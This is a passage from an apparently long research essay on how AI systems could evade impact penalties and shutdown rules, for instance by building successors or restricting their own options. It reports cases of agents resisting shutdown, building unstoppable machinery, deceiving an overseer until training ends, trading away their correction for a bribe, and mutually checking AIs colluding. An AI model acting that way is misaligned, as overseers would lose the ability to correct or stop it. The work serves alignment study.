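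She suggested going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent only while its task stays done, so that an agent that put the rescued vase back on the belt would lose its reward. If rewards are rare and designers can't change them, the designers could restart the inaction baseline from the state in which the agent last earned a reward. This second option would help a creator with a successor. As soon as the successor earned its first reward, the baseline would restart from a world that already contained it, and an idle creator would incur no further penalty.

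Armstrong commented that the stepwise baseline also makes an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would accept a loss now to limit its own later choices. His example was the robot that, on its way to a blue button, blocks itself from moving south towards the red one. The robot starts seven squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three squares of the red one before ending seven squares from it, while the detour takes 46 steps and goes out to thirty squares before coming back to seven.

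The red button is worth γⁿ from n squares away, and the penalty for each step is the change in that value. Most of the terms cancel in the sum, leaving a total penalty of 2(γ³ − γ⁷) for the direct route and 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) for the detour.

Now let the robot block itself from moving south for 31 turns, as a free action. The quickest way to the red button is then to stand just north of it, wait for the block to end, and step south on turn 32. The robot incurs one penalty of γ⁷ − γ³² for giving up its access. After that, walking to the blue button changes nothing, because the robot could still be in position before the block ended. With γ = 0.8 and a penalty weight of ½, the results are:

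| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Reward minus half the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.168 | 0.605 | −0.135 |
| Detour | 0.000 | 0.417 | −0.208 |
| Block, then direct route | 0.168 | 0.209 | 0.063 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot would stay where it is without the block, but with the block it goes straight to the blue button, along the route the penalty was supposed to discourage.

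The robot gains because the penalty depends on a hypothetical robot that heads for the red button, and the block slows only that hypothetical robot. Armstrong argues more generally that an agent can evade any penalty defined by its own possible future actions by restricting those actions, with or without a successor.

In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, he made the diagnosis more precise. If the formula contains no maximum over the agent's own actions, the penalty depends only on states of the world. It is then an ordinary reward, which gives an agent maximizing it no reason to limit its own choices. Twenty billion questions is a penalty of this kind. If the formula includes "the most the agent could get", the agent's available actions affect the score, and it can gain by removing some of them.

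The Alignment Newsletter objected that the example treats the block as something outside the environment. A full description of the robot's state should include whether it is blocked, which makes the penalty a function of states and removes the time-inconsistency. The robot still blocks itself, because blocked states score better than unblocked ones. The newsletter noted this too, and said the fault is that the penalty depends on whether the robot is restricted, which nobody wants.

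A reader of Armstrong's follow-up asked who calculates the penalty. If something outside the agent does, it could ignore the block and calculate as though every action were still available. This would work if the robot had only promised not to go south, but not if it had taken off its own legs, because "go south" would still be on the list of actions and would do nothing. A successor standing in the corridor is also a physical obstacle, so this repair doesn't work against it either.

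### Counting a future task only when both agents finish it

Also in 2020, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues published the future-tasks approach, which Naiff and Goel describe as a variant of relative reachability that is equivalent to it in deterministic environments. The agent earns extra reward for being able to complete an unknown later task. The designers also imagine a reference agent that starts from the baseline state and attempts the same task, to stop the real agent from preserving every option at other people's expense. The real agent gets the reward only once both have finished. If the real agent would need N steps and the reference agent would need N′, the task is worth γ^max(N, N′).

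With γ = 0.9 and N′ = 5, for example, an agent that needs seven steps gets 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478. One that needs three steps gets 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, the same as if it had needed five. An agent therefore loses reward by being slower than the reference agent but gains none by being faster. Since max(N, N′) is never less than N′, no policy can earn more of this extra reward than following the baseline does, at least in a deterministic world. The extra reward by itself therefore gives the agent no reason to take the sushi off the belt.

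With an inaction baseline, the approach should work against a successor as well as other penalties on losses do, and for the same reason. It also shares their weakness, which is that it doesn't limit gains.

Chance complicates the comparison. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, designers want to compare the agent's world with what this particular visitor would have done, not with an average over visitors. In a simulator, they can reuse the same random numbers in both branches, but nobody knows how to do this outside a simulator.

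Naiff and Goel add a difficulty that Armstrong's gridworlds leave out. A real agent calculates its impact from its own model of the world, so it could reduce the penalty by distorting that model. A creator that wrongly convinces itself that its successor would stand aside gets the same penalty as one whose successor really would. Later events won't correct the mistake, because the penalty depends on what the successor would do in cases that never occur.

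They also suggest learning what counts as impact from human ratings. If people rate outcomes, the penalty doesn't depend on what one particular agent could do, so σ has nothing to exploit. But designers would lose the early warning about abilities, and Naiff and Goel expect that a system might learn to exploit errors in the ratings. They leave open whether any existing measure would work against a sufficiently capable agent.

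### Penalties for agents that work in groups

Later work on impact penalties has moved towards groups of agents, mostly groups that the agents did not form themselves. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) computes one penalty from the state that a team produces together, such as where its robots have left the shelves. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, an algorithm divides the blame among a fixed list of members. This penalty suits the problem of successors because it depends on what the team does. But an agent built by one of the members would not be on the list, so it would receive no blame.

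*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. With the penalty, the share of these trap favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The agents could read one another's requests, but none had built another agent.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ continually, which could help while a creator is still building the successor. Once the successor exists and the creator does nothing, λ multiplies a penalty of zero, so raising it has no effect.

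Nayebi comes closest to the problem, with a model in which starting another agent is an explicit action. The penalty is the average change in a set of auxiliary utilities between the agent's beliefs before and after its move. The imaginary "do nothing" action freezes the world, so the baseline is the present state. The familiar escape of doing nothing fails, because the creator is still penalized when its successor changes the utilities by rearranging the world. However, the creator is also penalized for changes that people make. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner had warned that comparing attainable utility with the current state would give an agent a strong reason to avoid being switched off. Nayebi's design counters this by ranking obedience above the penalty.

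Even so, Nayebi's proof relies on the assumption that every new agent inherits all five of its creator's objectives, not on the penalty, to make successors safe. That assumption rules out Armstrong's successor, which is built to escape a restriction that binds its creator.

None of these projects built Armstrong's gridworld with the teleporters and tested a penalized agent in it. Turner had recommended that experiment in 2020 to anyone looking for a way into AI safety, and Krakovna believed at the time that Armstrong was already working on it.

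## 2015–2025: shutdown rules that must also bind the agents an AI builds

Successors entered the debate about impact penalties as a loophole, but researchers who studied how to switch an AI system off made them part of the problem early on. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. For a system with a shutdown button, they listed five requirements:

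1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Without the fourth requirement, an agent could shut down on command while everything it had built carried on working.

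### Paying an agent not to care about the button

Let U_N measure success at the agent's normal goal, and let U_S reward the agent for shutting down safely after its shutdown button is pressed. If the reward from U_S is too small, the agent gains by preventing a press. If it is too large, the agent gains by causing one, perhaps by alarming the programmers into pressing the button. The two incentives cancel only if being shut down and continuing to operate are worth the same to the agent, and the right reward changes with the agent's prospects. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown, so it needs a larger reward.

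Utility indifference, a technique of Armstrong's, recalculates the amount for every action. In the simplified version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a final action a₂. Its utility is

- U_N if nobody presses the button,
- U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

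The first term adds the utility the agent could have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. On average, the agent gets E[U_N | no press; a₁] whether or not there is a press, so it has no reason to give up any utility to change the chance of one. It still shuts down when told to, because f doesn't depend on a₂, so the best final action after a press is the one with the highest U_S.

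This makes the rule a counterfactual constraint, since the agent's reward after a press depends on what it would have received without one. Until somebody presses the button, the agent acts exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes nobody will ever press it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) calls this "effective disbelief" and illustrates it with a coin. An agent that is certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair will do the same if it gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because its bets affect its reward only if the coin lands tails.

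The equivalence holds for events that the agent can't influence, but an agent can usually influence a button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An indifferent agent that just watches expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, then "no press" implies heads, and it expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. Like the helper in the red-button story, the arm changes what the rule measures by behaving differently in different cases. However, the arm responds to a coin, not to its creator's policy, and Soares and colleagues don't consider a successor that reads a policy.

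### Machinery that nobody can stop

They thought a better treatment of counterfactuals might solve the problem with the arm. The fourth requirement looked harder. In their example, an agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. It can make the machinery come to a safe halt when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this takes slightly more work. Here is the calculation with illustrative numbers:

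| | Machinery that stops | Machinery that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 99 | 100 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation, f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The agent prefers the machinery that doesn't stop, whether or not it expects the shutdown button to be pressed. Changing −1,000 to −1,000,000 wouldn't help, because the compensation would rise to match. Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent won't give up any utility, however little, to make its successors obey shutdown commands.

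The compensation can't easily be repaired, because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximizer until somebody presses the button has to prefer 100 to 99. But an agent that would sacrifice anything to keep its creations stoppable might use all its resources repeatedly checking that they can stop. Soares and colleagues also didn't want to add a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons, because the agent would then search for something that the penalty's definition missed. They compared this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Such a search might find something like the successor Armstrong described in 2020.

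The machinery fails to stop without reading anyone's policy. Policy-reading wouldn't gain the creator anything here either, because the compensation cancels whatever a successor is expected to do to U_S after a press. (This is an inference from the formula.)

One rule in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* seems better protected against successors, though its example contains none. A robot hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear them. It soon gives everybody a wristband to sell more drinks. Under the revised rule, its reward for a sale depends on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The calculation starts at the beginning of the evening and assumes a fixed policy under which the robot builds nothing, so a successor built later can't affect it, whatever it reads.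 According to the paper, though, such a rule is no use when people want an event to give them actual control over the agent. It therefore wouldn't work for a shutdown button, which has to respond to real presses.

### A second assembly line

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) blames part of the 2015 failure on a model that places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. If the reward function is stored in the agent's own hardware, the agent has a reason to protect it, because a successor with a different reward function would score lower on the current one. Holtman tested this idea in a simulated car factory.

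Each turn, the factory's agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. It can instead build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press a "stop making petrol cars" button earlier or later. A petrol car earns 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, and an electric car always earns 1. Unless the agent lobbies, people press the button at the end of turn six. With these rewards, the agent lobbies for a delay. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying, but raising it to 2.5 makes the agent lobby for an earlier press.

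Holtman's correction works out the balance at the moment of the press and pays the agent

f_c = V(R_N) − V(R_S),

where R_N and R_S are the rewards that apply before and after the press. V(R) is the value of the future, measured by R, to an agent in the same position whose only reward function is R. With this payment, the agent doesn't lobby at all.

The agent then gets the chance to build a second assembly line that makes only petrol cars, with a subagent in charge. One available subagent stops when the main agent sends a signal, and the other can't receive signals. They cost the same. Holtman compared four designs:

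| Main agent | Second line it builds | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Stoppable | For a later press |
| Full compensation | Either | None |
| Full compensation plus a penalty | Stoppable | None |
| 90% of the compensation | Stoppable | A little, for a later press |

With full compensation, the agent plans as if the press will never come, so it has no preference about whether the line can stop. The penalty restores its preference for a line that can stop by subtracting 10,000 from the normal reward whenever V(R_S), the value an agent could expect from pursuing the post-press rewards, is below 5.

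Suppose the factory runs forever and γ = 0.9. With an unstoppable line, the post-press agent would earn 10 per turn from electric cars and lose 20 per turn from petrol cars, so V(R_S) = −100 and the penalty applies. A stoppable line takes one turn to react, so the agent would lose 10 once and then earn 10 per turn, which makes V(R_S) = 80 and avoids the penalty.

The penalty creates no incentive to lobby, because it doesn't depend on when people press the button. Giving the agent only 90% of the compensation, with no penalty, does create one, because the agent then cares a little about what happens after the press. That is enough to rule out the unstoppable line, but it also makes some lobbying for a delay worthwhile. Another small fault of both designs with full compensation is that they send the stop signal only after the press, so the second line makes ten more petrol cars.

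A larger gap remains if the second line makes only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, not engines, so none of the four agents has a reason to make that line stoppable. Holtman considers several remedies, such as a market in which parts with built-in stop functions are always cheaper, but relies mainly on the agent's self-interest. An agent unsure what it will need later should want to keep control of what it builds. This is plausible for an ordinary maximizer, but Armstrong's mazes contain a counterexample, in which an agent penalized for gaining ability does better with a successor it can't control.

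A large enough offer can also outweigh the compensated agent's self-interest in keeping its correction. When a visitor offers it free petrol cars to delete the correction, it refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the visitor has to offer about 5,000 cars.

None of the factory's subagents reads its creator's policy. The main proof rules out anything that could, because it assumes that the rest of the world is "blind" to which reward function is in the agent's hardware. The following example shows why this assumption matters. It is an inference from the formula, not one of Holtman's simulations.

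In the factory without a second line, normal production from the press onward would have been worth 200, and electric cars are worth 100. After a press, the agent gets 100 from electric cars and 200 − 100 in compensation, the same total of 200 it would get without a press. But suppose it builds a successor that sabotages the electric line only if it finds a creator whose sole reward function is R_S. Such a creator exists only in the compensation formula. If the sabotage would leave that imaginary creator with 5, the penalty doesn't apply, but the compensation rises to 195 and the total to 295. The real agent now gains 95 if somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to cause a press.

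This is Armstrong's construction in a new setting. The formula puts a different agent in the creator's place, and the successor treats that agent differently. Holtman also gives a more complicated design whose proof doesn't rely on the blindness assumption.

### An agent that ignores its influence on other agents

Another way to stop a creator from exploiting its successor's reactions is to make it plan as though it had no influence over them. The 2021 post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a rule of this kind, mainly as a defence against deception. The agent has a causal diagram in which arrows show how decisions and outcomes influence one another. Before it decides, it cuts the last arrow on every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, and instead uses a fixed estimate of what that agent will do. It treats its own future decisions the same way.

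For example, suppose an AI system goes through several training rounds with an overseer and then some without one, and can't tell which round it is in. Misbehaving in training earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while misbehaving later earns 4. An ordinary planner has a reason to behave well until the overseer is gone. An LCDT agent ignores any effect its actions have on the overseer, so it gains nothing by waiting and misbehaves in training, where programmers can catch it. The drawback is that it also has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it ignores any effect the request would have on that person.

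The rule works only if somebody has marked which nodes are agents, which is difficult for a successor that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a successor's work would add 50 to the creator's utility, building it would subtract 2, and the creator estimates a fixed 10% chance that it will build one.

- If the diagram marks the successor as an agent, the creator expects 0.1 × 50 = 5 from it whether or not it builds it. Building only loses 2, so the creator doesn't build, and it sees no benefit in programming clever responses to its own policy.
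- If the diagram treats the successor as a mechanism, building is worth 50 − 2 = 48. The creator can also plan the successor's reaction to each of its policies, as it might plan the movements of a clock.

These numbers are inferred from the proposal, since the post's test problems include self-modification but no successor that reads its creator's policy. The post warns that its guarantees disappear if the agent models a human as a collection of parts, none of which is an agent. A successor seems even more likely than a human to be modeled this way, because its creator assembles it from parts and knows every line of its program.

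Marking the successor correctly can give the creator contradictory beliefs. In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a reader imagined an LCDT agent that burns somebody's kite. The agent must not believe that burning the kite affects the owner's choices, so it is nearly certain that the kite is gone but also fairly confident that the owner is still flying it. A successor makes the contradiction worse, because if the creator builds nothing, there is no successor to make the choice. One defender of the proposal accepted such contradictions because they arise only at the moment of decision and don't affect what the agent learns.

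The same reader argued that an agent completely indifferent to its influence on other agents can't reliably avoid creating them. I think this is the more serious problem for shutdown, because an LCDT agent that creates a successor as a side effect has no reason to make it stoppable.

### Indifference to how long it runs

Some later definitions of the shutdown problem leave successors out. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad also sets aside the requirement that a system stay correctable as it evolves, and argues that existing solutions make models perform much worse.

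In 2025, Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer time. When offered both, the agent chooses at random. It still has preferences between futures of the same length, which makes it useful. Under some further assumptions, such an agent never gives anything up to change its chance of an early shutdown.

Suppose an agent that makes cars can leave the button alone or block it, at the cost of one car:

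| | Chance of early shutdown | Cars if early | Cars if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 9 | 29 | 27 |

An agent that maximizes its average score blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of run and ignores how likely each length is. It leaves the button alone because doing so scores 10 rather than 9 at one length and 30 rather than 29 at the other.

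Thornley recognises that the agent might build new agents that resist shutdown, but expects the risk to be manageable. Copying a trained model exactly is easy, and an exact copy has the same indifference. Making a capable agent without that indifference would probably take a new round of training. Overseers could watch for this, and the first agent would face the problem of controlling the new one.

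This reassurance applies better to copies than to a purpose-built successor, because an agent that is indifferent to the length of its own run can still prefer to build a machine that ignores shutdown commands. Suppose the agent also values cars made after it has shut down, and that by giving up one car it can build a machine that will make 20 more. If the machine ignores shutdown commands, the agent gets 29 cars instead of 10 after an early shutdown and 49 instead of 30 after a late one, so it builds the machine. If the machine would stop when its creator does, it would make none of these cars, and the agent wouldn't build it. This is an inference from Thornley's rule, and it doesn't depend on the machine reading its creator's policy.

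### A guarantee that assumes inheritance

Nayebi, by contrast, keeps the fourth requirement. The agent can "spawn" another agent by supplying the new agent's source code, trained weights or just a prompt. The original agent counts as corrigible only if, in every future round, every agent it spawns obeys shutdown, leaves the switch alone and spawns only corrigible agents.

The main theorem limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step during T rounds. This probability is at most

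ε × C × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾),

where ε combines the errors in the agent's learned objectives and in its planning, and C gets smaller as the designers' safety margins grow. With γ = 0.9, the sum in brackets is about 17 for ten rounds and about 339,000 for a hundred, so a useful guarantee over a long run needs extremely small errors. For γ of one half or more, the proof also requires designers to limit the size of the rewards.

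The theorem covers spawned agents only because it assumes that they inherit their creator's objectives, and its definitions have no separate case for a new agent that reads its creator's policy. The design does add a pause, because the agent's highest priority is to wait for human approval before it acts. A creator would have to ask before spawning a successor, and a person would have to decide whether the proposed code was safe.

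### Checking a successor's code

Nayebi proves that no program can make this decision correctly in every case. The proof uses the halting problem, a classic result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

1. Take any program P.
2. Build an agent that runs P and does nothing else unless P stops. If P stops, the agent takes a forbidden action.
3. This agent ever misbehaves if and only if P stops.
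4. A checker that was right about every agent could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Nayebi was concerned with agents whose values an attacker had overwritten, but the argument also applies to successors. Replace the forbidden action like this:

*Run P. If P ever stops, read the creator's policy and respond to it.*

This successor acts on its creator's policy if and only if P stops, so no general test can determine from a successor's code whether it will ever act on that policy. This extension is an inference, but it needs only the one substitution.

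The result still allows checkers that sometimes reject a harmless program. A designer could approve only successors that have no access to their creator's code or behaviour. This would exclude a successor that contains an instruction to read the policy but never runs it, which is a small loss. A designer could also require successors to be written in a restricted language. Tennenholtz's programs have no loops and so always stop, and a computer can work out what any two modal agents will do to each other.

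Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept restrictions on the kinds of agent they may build. That may be true of AI companies, but it matters less when the builder is an AI system that has to ask permission. The restriction still works only for successors created through the spawn action, so it misses a helper that a robot assembles from spare parts without submitting any code.

Nayebi's preferred solution is to check for violations only within a limited time. A randomized procedure can efficiently decide whether a given agent in a given environment breaks the rules within a fixed number of steps H, provided H grows only moderately with the size of the agent's description. The developer can also prove the verdict to an outsider without revealing the agent's weights. Running the agent many times wouldn't be enough, because a successor that misbehaves once in a million runs would pass a thousand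 test runs 99.9% of the time.

A successor can defeat the time limit by waiting until step H + 1. Reading its creator's policy adds a further problem, though this is again an inference. The check covers one agent in one environment, and a successor's environment includes its creator. A successor that passes the check with a creator that heads for the red button may still fail with one that sits still, which the designers in the original story overlooked. To rule out σ, the check would have to cover every policy the creator might follow. Even a creator that never reacts to what it sees has 4¹⁰ different plans for ten turns with four possible moves, which is more than a million. If the successor could see only the creator's first two moves, it could distinguish just 16 cases.

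## 2022–2026: how much of the creator's policy the successor has to see

A successor can respond to any difference between two policies if it reads its creator's whole policy, and to none if it learns nothing about it. Real systems will mostly fall in between. One AI system might be able to send test questions to another without seeing the other's code, or might know only which company built it. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory of program games to cases like these.

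### A map from programs to beliefs

Let Σ be the finite set of programs that the players can submit. In the original program game, each program receives the other's source code. In the new version, it receives a belief, which is a list of probabilities, one for each program in Σ. The transparency map τ₁ gives the belief that player 1's program receives for each program player 2 might submit, and τ₂ does the same for player 2's program. Player 1's payoff from submitting p₁ against p₂ is then

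U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(τ₁(p₂)), p₂(τ₂(p₁))).

A pair of programs is an equilibrium under τ if neither player gains by submitting a different program while the maps stay the same.

At one extreme, τ₁(p₂) puts probability 1 on p₂, so each program knows which program it faces, as in Tennenholtz's game. At the other, τ₁ and τ₂ are constant, so each program receives the same belief whatever the other player submits, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

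In between, a program has to decide what to do when it is unsure. DupocBot, for example, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will. Its new version runs this test on each program in its belief, adds up the probabilities of those that pass, and cooperates if the total is at least α, a number that measures its caution. If the belief puts 0.8 on programs that pass the test and 0.2 on a program that always defects, the new version cooperates when α is 0.8 or less. The original never cooperates with a defector, but the new version can, because its actual opponent may be the program it gave a probability of only 0.2.

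Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma remains an equilibrium whatever τ is, for the same reason as under full transparency.

### Deviations that the other side cannot detect

Duclaux and colleagues then ask when partial information makes no difference at all. They say that player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program p that player 1 might submit, every belief μ it might receive and every action x, Σ contains a program p′ such that

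- τ₂(p′) = τ₂(p), so player 2's program receives the same belief as before, and
- p′(μ) = x.

In other words, player 1 can always change what its program does without changing what the other program learns. Their theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which nobody randomizes over programs are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game in which nobody randomizes. The proof is short:

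1. Take an equilibrium (p₁, p₂) in which the programs play a₁ and a₂. Player 1's program receives the belief μ = τ₁(p₂).
2. Let x be a best reply to a₂ in the original game. Player 1 could submit a program that plays x on μ and looks the same to player 2's program as p₁ does.
3. Player 2's program would receive the same input and still play a₂, so player 1 would get u₁(x, a₂), the most that anyone can get against a₂.
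4. Since (p₁, p₂) is an equilibrium, this is no more than player 1 gets already. So a₁ is also a best reply to a₂.
5. The same argument works for player 2, so (a₁, a₂) is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, the players can reach any such equilibrium by submitting programs that ignore their input.

Steps 1 to 4 use only player 1's undetectable deviations, so if only one player has such deviations, that player must still be playing a best reply.

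In a Prisoner's Dilemma example, two companies, Red and Blue, each sell three programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and a "loyalist" that cooperates only with programs from its own company. The maps reveal only a program's company. Two Red loyalists cooperate and get 2 each, but player 1 can get 3 by switching to Red's defector. Player 2's loyalist would still cooperate, because the maps would still show a Red opponent. By the theorem, no other pair of these programs can sustain cooperation either.

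If Red stops selling its defector, a player who wants to defect against a Red loyalist has to use a Blue program. The loyalist detects this and defects too, so the player gets at most 1. Two Red loyalists are now an equilibrium. Each still learns only a company name, but the name now carries information about behaviour.

Tests have the same weakness the company name had at first. If a player sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program's owner can change its behaviour on all other inputs without the player noticing.

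A map can reveal only so much before undetectable deviations disappear. For them to remain possible, each group of programs that look alike to the other player must contain at least one program for each action, so the number of different signals times the number of actions can't exceed the number of programs. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four signals.

### Eight programs and a blurred signal

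The theorem covers signals that hide every change in behaviour. To see what happens when signals hide only some changes, Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight programs. Two of these, DupocBot and its mirror image CupodBot, search for proofs. One program always cooperates and another always defects. The remaining four run the other program against test opponents. For example, TitForTatBot runs the other program against the one that always cooperates, then copies the other program's move. The payoffs, which differ slightly from those used so far, are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator.

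They started with full transparency and computed every equilibrium, including those in which players randomize over programs. The equilibria fall into three groups: those in which both players always cooperate, those in which both always defect, and a single mixture in which both cooperate 11 times in 18. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, where each player uses it with probability at least 1/9.

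They used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games, to find out which equilibrium a population would reach. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator. When they added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

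They then blurred the signals. If the other player submits p, the belief gives each program q a probability proportional to

exp(−d(p, q)/T),

where d(p, q) is the distance between the two programs and T sets the amount of blur. When T is close to zero, nearly all the probability falls on p, and when T is very large, every program is about equally likely. They measured distance in two ways. The behavioural distance counts the opponents against which p and q act differently, and the code distance measures how much editing would turn one program's code into the other's.

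To compare the two, they calculated a transparency level t, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs make 3 bits of uncertainty, so at t = 0.5 a signal leaves 1.5 bits. They tried every level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with all eight programs using the same caution α. This is the lowest level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

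| Caution α | Behavioural distance | Code distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With α = 0.8 and the behavioural distance, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. One step higher, at 0.48, the players can sustain full cooperation, and all the simulated populations reach it, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except at a few low levels of behavioural transparency, where they cycle forever and both sides cooperate in about a fifth of encounters. Duclaux and colleagues care about this because AI systems that are supposed to check each other might cooperate against the people who rely on the checks.

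The single threshold depends on an unproved assumption. In two pairings, DupocBot has to find a short proof that its own search would fail against the program that always defects. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists, which is also why some of PrudentBot's matches remain undecided. The results in the table hold if there is no such proof. If there is one, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in separate intervals at low transparency.

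Whether full cooperation is possible depends on which programs the signal separates as well as on how much information it carries. At t = 0.5 and α = 0.8, full cooperation is possible with the behavioural distance but not with the code distance.

The theorem also doesn't explain why players defect below the threshold. At any level above zero, the eight programs all have different behavioural signals, so no player has undetectable deviations. Cooperation fails because these programs respond to a difference only if it pushes the total past α. A creator can instead give its successor a program that responds to any difference, however small.

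### Paying to look

Reading another program may also take time or cost money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In one example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses all her money and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, she chooses not to trust the assistant.

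Now let Alice pay $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and learn what it will do. She can't always check, because if she did, the company would always cooperate and she could save the fee. In the equilibrium where she sometimes trusts the company, both sides randomize:

- Let p be the probability that the assistant defects. In thousands of dollars, blind trust is worth 25(1 − p) − 100p to Alice, and simulating is worth 25(1 − p) − 7. These are equal when p = 0.07.
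- Let s be the probability that Alice simulates. The company gets 25 by cooperating and 150(1 − s) by defecting. These are equal when s = 5/6.

On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. If the fee fell to $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, because s depends only on the company's payoffs, but the assistant would defect only 1% of the time.

In this example, Alice learns exactly what the assistant will do. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider a weaker form of reading, which reveals the probabilities in a program's policy but not how its coin tosses will land. In their version, Alice and the program's owner, Bob, each gain 20 if the program cooperates, and she loses 100 if it defects. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any program that cooperates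 at least five times in six, since her expected gain at that rate is 20 × 5/6 − 100 × 1/6 = 0. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a program that cooperates more often. But Alice can't recover her fee if the program cooperates only five times in six, so she doesn't simulate, and she walks away as before. They prove that this kind of simulation never helps in a game where the simulated program sees the other player's move before acting.

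It can help if Alice has another option that the program can't distinguish from full trust. Suppose she can secretly choose partial trust, where she gains 10 if the program cooperates and loses 25 if it defects. A program now has to cooperate about 88% of the time to earn her full trust, which is then worth about 5.9 to her. In equilibrium, Bob also occasionally submits a pure defector, which makes simulation worth a small fee.

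Neither limit does much to stop a creator's successor. The creator can easily give the successor access to its own policy, and the successor responds to the policy itself, so it doesn't have to predict any coin tosses.

Noise is another possible limit. According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player observes the first player's choice with even slight noise. In the earlier example of two firms whose profit per unit is 30 minus their combined output, a firm that visibly commits to 15 units earns 112.5 because its rival cuts back to 7.5. If the rival instead gets a slightly unreliable report of the first firm's output, but is sure that the firm will produce 15, it treats a report of 11 as an error and still produces 7.5. The first firm would then do better to produce 11.25 and earn about 126.6, so the rival was wrong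 to be sure of 15. The only output the rival can correctly be sure of is 10, which is what each firm would produce if they moved at the same time.

This works because the rival can reconsider what the report means. But a successor's program fixes its response to each signal in advance, so noise weakens the response without removing it.

### Showing something only to those who will act on it as agreed

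Transparency can also do harm. In another 2023 example, two people could start a profitable business together, and one would keep the profits in a password-protected account. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, the person choosing it would expect to be robbed and refuse to join. Both would be better off if simulation were too difficult to be worthwhile.

One answer, from DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2022), is to use devices that let programs decide what to reveal and to whom. Their main example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing whether country 2's army is strong, and country 2 accepts or goes to war.

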